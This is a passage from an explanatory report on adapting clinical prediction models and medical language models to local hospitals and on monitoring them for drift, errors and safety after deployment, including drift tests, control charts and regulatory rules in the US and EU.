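Retraining and recalibration also helped a Dutch model that predicts readmission or death within seven days of leaving intensive care. *Predicting Readmission or Death After Discharge From the ICU* tested the model at a second Dutch centre before and after these changes, and HealthITAnalytics' *Retraining Improves Performance of ICU Predictive Analytics Model* reports that its predictions improved significantly.

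Local data do not always produce a better model, however. Zhang and colleagues also predicted deaths among intensive-care patients in the American South. A model trained on about 18,000 patients from other regions reached an AUROC of 0.879, while one trained on data from the South, which had about 10,800 patients in total, reached 0.852. The regions were evidently similar enough that the larger dataset produced the better model. A hospital should therefore compare a retrained model with the original on local patients left out of the training, because retraining from scratch on fewer cases can lose useful patterns the original had learned.

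### Instructions and guidelines for language models

A hospital can often adapt an LLM by changing its input rather than the model itself. The simplest method is to place local instructions before every question. These can state the country, the tests and drugs available, and when to call for help. Even a short instruction needs testing, because a single sentence about the setting changed the model's accuracy in Fukushima's radiology experiment.

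The best practical example is Penda Health in Kenya, where staff had to stop GPT-4o from requesting tests the clinics could not do. A hospital can make this kind of change to a model's instructions within a day and undo it as quickly. But long instructions make every request more expensive, and the model may fail to follow one of them. A new instruction can also change answers to questions it was not meant to affect, as Jeon and Lee's results on confidence suggest.

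Retrieval suits hospitals with more guidance than fits comfortably into one prompt. Software splits the local guidelines into short passages and turns each into an embedding. When a doctor asks a question, the software finds the passages with the most similar embeddings and adds them to the prompt. The hospital can update its advice by replacing a document, and the doctor can check the answer against the passage it came from.

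A model that searches local guidelines can fail to find the right passage or fail to follow it. If the search finds the right passage for 90% of questions, and the model follows a correct passage 90% of the time, only 81% of answers will be based on the right passage. Testing the search and the answer separately shows which one needs work. An old version of a guideline left in the document store is particularly dangerous, because the model can quote it accurately and still give withdrawn advice. Doctors may also take a quoted passage as proof that the answer is right, even if the passage applies to a different group of patients.

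Fine-tuning changes the model's weights and can teach it a fixed format, local abbreviations or a skill that is hard to describe in instructions. It is a poor way to keep up with guidelines, because every revision means preparing examples, training again and repeating the tests, and a single outdated fact is hard to remove from the weights. Fine-tuning also requires an open model or a provider that offers the service. For most hospitals, it makes sense to start with instructions, add retrieval for guidance that changes, and fine-tune only if tests show a remaining weakness that training could fix.

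### What medical fine-tuning improves and what it damages

Developers also fine-tune LLMs on general medical text before hospitals receive them. This can help with the task the models are trained for. For example, fine-tuning made the ConfiDx models much better at recognising uncertain diagnoses, and OpenBioLLM was the most accurate model on Testoni and Calixto's questions about procedures.

The gains may not extend to tasks outside the training. OpenBioLLM's confidence was the least reliable on those same questions. The performance of Google's MedGemma models fell more than that of the others when exam questions had no answer options, and MedGemma did only slightly better than the general Gemma model on Jeon and Lee's checklist task. These comparisons do not show that fine-tuning was the cause, but they are good reason not to assume a medical model will be better at every medical task.

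Fine-tuning can make a model lose abilities, which researchers call forgetting, because it adjusts many of the weights that support the model's other skills. If the new examples contain only exam questions, nothing in the training penalises the model for getting worse at summarising notes or declining a dangerous request. Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing general examples into the training, as De Fauw's team mixed in scans from the old device, or by leaving the original weights fixed and training a small add-on. The add-on can still change behaviour on other tasks while it is active, but the hospital can switch it off.

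Medical fine-tuning can remove most of a model's caution, but it does not always do much harm. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave 15 LLMs 1,100 medical requests that called for refusal, caution or redirection to safe care. The general model Llama 3.1 8B responded unsafely to 1.6% of them, while three medical models from the same family did so for 4.8%, 23.9% and 61.2%.

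How a model is fine-tuned seems to affect its safety more than which model it starts from. The medical model Aloe has one version built from the Llama family and another from Qwen2.5. The general Llama and Qwen models gave unsafe responses to 1.6% and 20.7% of requests, respectively, while the Aloe versions did so for 23.9% and 22.6%. Two versions are too few to be sure of this. The percentages also don't show how often a model would give unsafe answers in ordinary use, because the requests were deliberately dangerous and GPT-5 judged the responses, with experts checking a sample.

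Yang, Jin and colleagues (2024) had earlier reported a similar result in *Ensuring Safety and Trust*, which tested 11 LLMs on 1,000 questions about fairness, privacy, truthfulness and other aspects of safety. The two medical models, PMC-LLaMA and Meditron, came last with average scores of 0.22 and 0.29, while GPT-4 scored 0.71. Yang and colleagues consider fine-tuning a likely cause, but they also found that newer and larger models tended to score higher, so the models' age may explain part of the gap. Li's comparison of models within one family is better evidence, although its medical models may differ from the others in more than their medical training.

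A hospital that buys or makes a fine-tuned model should therefore run the same tests on it and on the general version. The tests should include tasks outside the fine-tuning data and requests the model ought to refuse, because a higher score on medical questions would not show whether the model had become worse at handling either.

### Testing a model that only one hospital uses

A serious objection to local adaptation is that it undermines external validation. If 100 hospitals each fine-tune a model, a published test of the original doesn't fully apply to any of the 100 versions. Small hospitals have too few cases to test their own version well. An adapted model may also do worse outside the conditions it was adapted to, which matters if the hospital merges with another, receives patients from a new area or changes its equipment.

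Zhang and colleagues' experiment with the artificial feature shows how this can happen. In the test region, the feature usually gave the opposite of the true outcome. A model trained on that region's patients learned the reversed link and reached an AUROC of 0.963, compared with about 0.87 for a model without the feature. The model trained on local patients would have looked excellent in a local test but failed in any region where the link ran the other way.

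One argument for adapting a model is that a hospital needs one that works for its own patients, and an unchanged model can perform differently from one hospital to another. The AUROC of the unadapted ELDER-ICU model ranged from 0.698 to 0.864 across centres. Researchers can test an adaptation method by applying the same steps at several hospitals and measuring the results on patients left out of each local training set. Wong's study of the second Epic model came close to this, since each of the four health systems had fine-tuned the model on its own data. A fifth hospital could reasonably expect the same steps to work, but it would still have to check.

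The reply is convincing for thresholds and recalibration, which change only one or two numbers that anyone can inspect and leave the original model's ranking results valid. It is weaker for fine-tuning and retraining, which can add a shortcut that works well in every local test until something at the hospital changes. Testing the adapted model on data from a later period can expose some of these shortcuts, as can testing it on another hospital's patients, even if nobody plans to use it there. A large drop in performance at the other hospital would be a good reason to find out which features the model relies on, though it would not prove that the model is unsafe at the hospital it was adapted for.

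The hospital should also keep the original model and test it and the adapted model on the same held-out patients. With 100 cases among 5,000 patients, gains as large as those at ELDER-ICU's two Asian sites would probably be detectable, but a gain of 0.01 would not. If a hospital can't show that the larger change helped, it should keep the original model and adjust only its threshold or probabilities.

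## Monitoring a system in use and deciding when to change it

A system that passes every local test can still fail later, for example when the laboratory replaces a machine, a new disease arrives or doctors start treating patients differently. Hospitals therefore need to keep checking the system while they use it. They most want to know whether its answers are right, but that information usually takes the longest to get.

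| What the hospital watches | When it knows | A problem this can show | A problem this can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | At once | A laboratory result stops arriving | The same findings now carry a different risk |
| Predictions and alert rates | Within days | A scanner upgrade doubles the number of flagged patients | The number of alerts is normal, but they concern the wrong patients |
| Staff responses | Within days or weeks | Nurses dismiss nearly every alert | Staff accept bad advice |
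| Accuracy and calibration | Days later for sepsis, years later for some cancers | Predicted risks are too high | Anything that went wrong recently |

### Testing whether the inputs have changed

A hospital can compare its latest patients with those the model learned from. One common test, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), compares how similar patients are within each group with how similar they are across the two groups. If both groups come from the same source, these similarities should be equal on average.

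MMD² = average similarity of two old patients + average similarity of two new patients − 2 × average similarity of an old and a new patient

Suppose doctors ordered a lactate test for 40% of earlier patients and 60% of recent ones. A pair of patients gets a similarity score of 1 if both had the test or neither did, and 0 otherwise. The average score is 0.52 for two earlier patients (0.4² + 0.6²), 0.52 for two recent patients, and 0.48 for one of each. MMD² is therefore 0.52 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.48 = 0.08, where 0 would mean no difference.

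To check whether chance could explain the difference between the two groups, the software pools the patients, splits them at random thousands of times and recalculates the difference each time. With 50 patients in each group, about 7% of random splits produce a difference at least as large as the original. With 200 in each, only about 1 in 10,000 do. A small hospital may therefore need weeks to confirm a change that a large one would detect in days.

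Real records contain many values, so researchers usually condense them first. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) monitored a model that predicts deaths on general medical wards in Toronto. They applied MMD to the model's predictions instead of its 91 inputs because this worked best on artificial shifts. Each test covered patients from a 14-day period.

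Frequent testing also produces false alarms. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run daily for a year, would give about 18 warnings even if nothing had changed. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* that hospitals should use methods with known error rates. A stricter cut-off reduces false alarms but delays detection of real changes.

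### Charting accuracy over time

Once outcomes are available, a hospital can plot them on a control chart, which marks the range that chance would normally produce. Suppose a sepsis model raises 200 alarms a month and 20% of them have usually been correct. The usual limits are three standard errors on either side:

limits = p ± 3 × √[p(1 − p) / n] = 0.20 ± 3 × √(0.20 × 0.80 / 200) = 0.20 ± 0.085

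The hospital would investigate any month in which fewer than 11.5% or more than 28.5% of alarms were correct. If the true share fell to 10%, the first month's result would trigger an investigation about 80% of the time. But if it fell to 16%, only about one month in twenty would.

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart detects small, lasting declines sooner because it adds up the monthly shortfalls. In percentage points, with an allowance of 2 points for ordinary variation:

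new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + 20 − this month's share − 2)

If the hospital investigated when the total reached 8, it would notice a fall to 16% after about five months on average, instead of about 20 months. Neither chart counts missed cases, so staff also need to check for sepsis among patients the model did not flag.

### Harmless drift and hidden harm

A change in the inputs doesn't always make a model less accurate. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied 239,235 chest X-rays from a three-site hospital system in Ontario. Their test detected the arrival of COVID-19 after some delay, but the model's average AUROC over 14 findings hardly changed.

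That stable average does not prove that patients were safe, because a model can rank 14 familiar findings well without detecting a new disease such as COVID-19. When the researchers simulated other shifts, results for individual findings also changed more than the average did.

The test's sensitivity depended on what changed. It detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but did not detect an increase in patients aged 65 and over until it reached 30%. With 500 images in each group, the test never reliably detected an increase in the share of men, but with 4,000 it did once the increase reached 40%.

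Subasri and colleagues linked some of the warnings in Toronto to worse model performance. At one hospital, a change in the number of BNP and D-dimer tests, which doctors use to look for heart failure and blood clots, was associated with a fall of 0.12 in AUROC for patients with respiratory disease. However, a switch to a more sensitive troponin test, used to diagnose heart attacks, caused no detectable shift at two other hospitals.

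A model can also become dangerous while its inputs look normal. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* describes a hypothetical model trained before vaccination to predict deaths from COVID-19. It would greatly overestimate the risk if used after vaccination. If people with similar X-rays had become less likely to die, a test of the images alone could not detect the change.

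Leaving an old model in use can lead to a modest increase in errors. Guo and colleagues estimated this increase for a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 and used in 2017–2019. Per 100 patients, the model would miss one more of the 11 with sepsis and raise seven more false alarms among the other 89 than it had in the earlier period.

### Sepsis alerts during the pandemic

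The best-known failure of a deployed model during COVID-19 came to light when nurses at the University of Michigan complained of too many alerts from the first Epic Sepsis Model. The university switched off the alerts in April 2020. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao et al., 2021) then counted the alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's. The share of patients with an alert each day rose from 9% three weeks before a system's first COVID-19 case to 21% three weeks after it.

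Total alerts rose much less, by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so they had 35% fewer patients, and those who remained were sicker. If alerts had stayed at 953 a day, the share of patients with an alert would still have risen to 14%.

The study did not measure accuracy, so it can't show that the model had become worse at recognising sepsis. Many of the additional alerts may have been for patients in real danger. But even a correct alert can be a burden when staff are overstretched, and the usual response to bacterial sepsis may not suit a patient with COVID-19.

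The pandemic did not cause a surge in sepsis alerts everywhere. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* followed models at two German hospitals. At one, the share of stays with a sepsis alert rose from 11.9% in 2018 to 17.2% in 2021, although about 1.7% of patients had sepsis in both years. The rise began before the pandemic, and the researchers think it probably reflects the growing number of observations in each patient's record. At the other hospital, the share stayed just under 13% from 2019 to 2021.

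Even if the first hospital's model had flagged every patient with sepsis, at most 14% of its alerts could have been correct in 2018 and 10% in 2021. The study's stable net benefit is little reassurance, because at the model's alert threshold of about 2.7%, a false alarm counts only 1/36 as much as a correct alert. Five more false alarms per 100 patients would barely change the net benefit, but staff would still have to deal with them. The researchers simulated deployment on past records, and several of them work for Dedalus, the company that developed the models.

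### When successful treatment makes a model look wrong

A model's measured accuracy can fall because doctors act on its predictions and prevent the outcomes it predicted. Suppose 100 patients have a 40% risk of dying, another 900 have a 5% risk, and the model predicts both risks correctly. Without treatment, 85 patients die and the AUROC is 0.70. If doctors treat the 100 high-risk patients and halve their deaths, 65 patients die. The AUROC drops to 0.61, and the model appears to have predicted 31% too many deaths. A control chart could then signal a failure even though the model helped save 20 lives.

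As in the earlier recalibration example, retraining on that year's records could lead doctors to stop treating the high-risk group. If they stopped, 20 more patients would die the next year. Retraining again would then bring back the 40% prediction and the treatment, and the hospital could keep alternating between treating the group and not treating it.

By contrast, sepsis alerts can make a model look better than it is, as described earlier. In both cases, the records reflect what doctors did as well as how ill the patients were.

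A hospital should at least record who saw each alert and what treatment followed. Simply comparing treated patients with untreated ones is misleading because doctors tend to treat sicker patients. Training a model only on untreated patients is flawed for the same reason.

Random assignment gives a fairer comparison. The Kenyan studies of AI Consult randomly assigned which clinicians had the tool, so researchers could use patients' results to judge whether it helped. A hospital can similarly introduce a model to its wards in random order. Once every ward has the model, there are no wards without it left to compare, and withholding alerts from some patients to restore the comparison is hard to justify if the alerts are known to work.

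### Updating on a schedule or after a warning

A hospital can update a model at fixed intervals or when monitoring gives a warning. With fixed intervals, staff can plan the work and correct for slow changes that no single test would detect. But they also end up changing models that are working well, and Ebrahim's simulations showed that unnecessary recalibration can make a model's predicted probabilities worse. Updating after a warning avoids some of these unnecessary changes and can be faster, but it depends on a test that may give false alarms or fail to detect real harm.

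Subasri and colleagues compared updating a model after a detected shift with updating it at fixed intervals, using records from 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. They simulated daily monitoring from March 2019 to August 2020 and found that updating after a detected shift worked better. It worked best when they used the previous 60 days of data and tested 1,000 hospital stays at a time with a strict cut-off (P < 0.01). Training for longer made the model forget useful patterns and fit the recent data too closely.

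The size of the benefit is uncertain. The paper reports that updating the model raised its AUROC by 0.44 compared with leaving it unchanged. Because AUROC can't exceed 1, the unchanged model could have scored at most 0.56, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.75 to 0.87 the paper reports for several groups of diseases. The researchers also appear to have chosen the settings using the same 18 months of data they used for the comparison. The study is reasonable evidence that warnings can help with deciding when to update a model, but other hospitals shouldn't copy its settings without testing them.

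*Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools* argues for combining several approaches to maintenance because each has different strengths. A hospital could review every model on a schedule, investigate warnings between reviews, and change a model only when there is evidence that the change would help.

An investigation should start with the data, because repairing a broken laboratory feed may solve the problem without changing the model. If alerts are overwhelming staff or putting patients at risk, the hospital should pause them while it looks for the cause. If the model has to change, the hospital can choose between a new threshold, recalibration and retraining, as it would when first adapting the model.

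### Monitoring language models without a correct answer

Many LLM tasks have no later outcome to check the output against. For example, nobody writes down the ideal summary of a patient's record. User ratings help only a little, because users rate few interactions. In *Deployment-Centered Evaluation*, Unell, Fuentes and colleagues (2026) studied an LLM built into an American medical centre's record system. Users had rated 1,196 of 74,729 interactions, or 1.6%. Resident doctors used the system often but rarely gave ratings, while nurses were much more likely to give them. In *Implementation of Large Language Models in Electronic Health Records*, Griot et al. found that feedback declined when their system moved from a pilot to routine use.

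Unell and colleagues trained a model to predict, before the LLM answered, whether the user would reject the response. It reached an AUROC of 0.72 when given the user's role, department and LLM version, compared with about 0.62 from the question alone. A hospital could use such predictions to choose which answers to review. But rejections don't reliably identify errors, since a doctor may reject a correct answer in the wrong format or accept a convincing mistake.

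*Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes just such a convincing mistake in Scout, an LLM tool that Duke University's health system uses to search and summarise patient records. While testing a discharge-summary task in April 2026, clinicians noticed that the model sometimes misread doses described in words and added them up incorrectly. The results looked plausible, so only reviewers who knew the conventions of clinical notes could spot the errors. No errors reached a patient's record. Duke instructed the model to copy medication details word for word and not to calculate doses, and later applied this rule for every Scout user.

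Duke also requires more testing as more people share a saved prompt. Before a group of about five people can try a prompt, it must be tested on at least five cases and succeed on accuracy, completeness and relevance in more than 85% of them. If only five cases are used, the prompt must succeed in all five, but one that succeeds 70% of the time would still have a 17% chance of passing. Wider use requires at least 30 test runs. By August 2026, two of the 752 saved prompts had full approval. Yeh and colleagues note that nobody has independently validated these thresholds.

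Stanford's system, ChatEHR, handles fixed tasks and open conversation differently. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of reference cases for each fixed task, with answers that clinicians have checked. Staff rerun these cases whenever the underlying LLM changes. They also track technical failures and what users do with the results, such as whether flagged patients receive the recommended follow-up.

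No set of reference cases can cover everything users might ask in open conversation. Stanford therefore checked summaries from a sample of sessions, statement by statement, against the patient's record. It estimated an average of 0.73 hallucinations (statements the record did not support) and 1.60 inaccuracies (statements the record contradicted) per summary. A hospital could plot these rates on a control chart, but they would not show whether a summary left out something important.

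Another LLM often does this checking, and it can also be wrong. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that an LLM judge that works well in one hospital may not work well in another, and recommends monitoring the judge and retesting it periodically. In *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2026) propose screening large numbers of answers with automatic checks and having people review the flagged answers.

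Kellogg and colleagues also suggest combining results from tasks that use the same ability, such as summarising. Suppose three summarising tools each normally make three serious errors a month, and one month each makes six. By chance, any one tool would make six or more errors in about 8% of months. The three tools together made 18 errors instead of the usual nine, and a total that high would occur by chance in only about one month in 200. Combining results could hide a fault in just one tool, so the hospital should still check each tool separately. The paper does not test this approach in a hospital.

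Unannounced vendor changes need a different check. *A Clinical Quality-Assurance Panel for Patient-Facing Black-Box Large Language Models in Healthcare* proposes asking the same test questions repeatedly, much as laboratories run control samples. *Human-anchored longitudinal comparison of generative AI with a bias-calibrated LLM-as-judge* found unannounced declines in general LLM services but did not study clinical use. Fixed questions cannot detect local changes, such as new laboratory units, so *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* recommends treating local changes separately from vendor updates.

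### Who does the monitoring

Hospitals often have no one clearly responsible for monitoring and maintaining AI models. For *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (2025), Owens, Griffen and Damaraju interviewed 21 clinicians, informatics specialists, computer scientists and legal experts. Participants widely recognised that models deteriorate, but the researchers found no well-established system for maintaining them, even at large academic hospitals. One participant described a laboratory computer system that produced wrong results for six months before a researcher happened to notice.

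Owens and colleagues argue that hospitals reward new projects more than maintenance. Hospitals may also have a reason not to look for problems, since they are not always liable for harm they did not know about. The people they interviewed all had some involvement in academic research, and they found many of them through personal contacts and recommendations. The interviews therefore help explain why monitoring gets neglected, but they can't show how common the neglect is.

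National figures also suggest large gaps in monitoring. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 65% of hospitals in a 2023 survey used predictive models. Of these, 61% had checked accuracy on their own patients and 44% had checked for bias. Some of those checks may have been one-off tests rather than continuing monitoring. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a plan for surveillance after release.

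*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) suggests that developers monitor the technology while hospitals monitor safety in daily work. This division is sensible, but developers may not see patients' outcomes and hospitals may not hear about model changes. A contract can require each side to share this information. The hospital should also name a person for each system with the authority to switch it off.

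### Rules for changing medical AI

In the United States, a significant change to an AI medical device can require a new FDA submission. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer get permission for specific changes in advance. Under FDA guidance finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, the plan describes the changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. For example, a manufacturer could retrain an image model for new scanners and release it without another submission if it follows the plan and meets the agreed standards. Using the model for a new purpose would normally fall outside the plan.

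The EU AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Changes that the manufacturer specified in the original assessment do not require a new one. The Act also requires manufacturers to monitor high-risk systems after sale, and it requires organisations that use them to follow the instructions and report serious incidents.

Those high-risk duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses listed in the Act, such as emergency patient triage, and the later date to AI in regulated products, including many medical devices. Meanwhile, manufacturers must follow the EU's existing medical device rules, which separately require them to monitor products after sale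 and assess significant changes.
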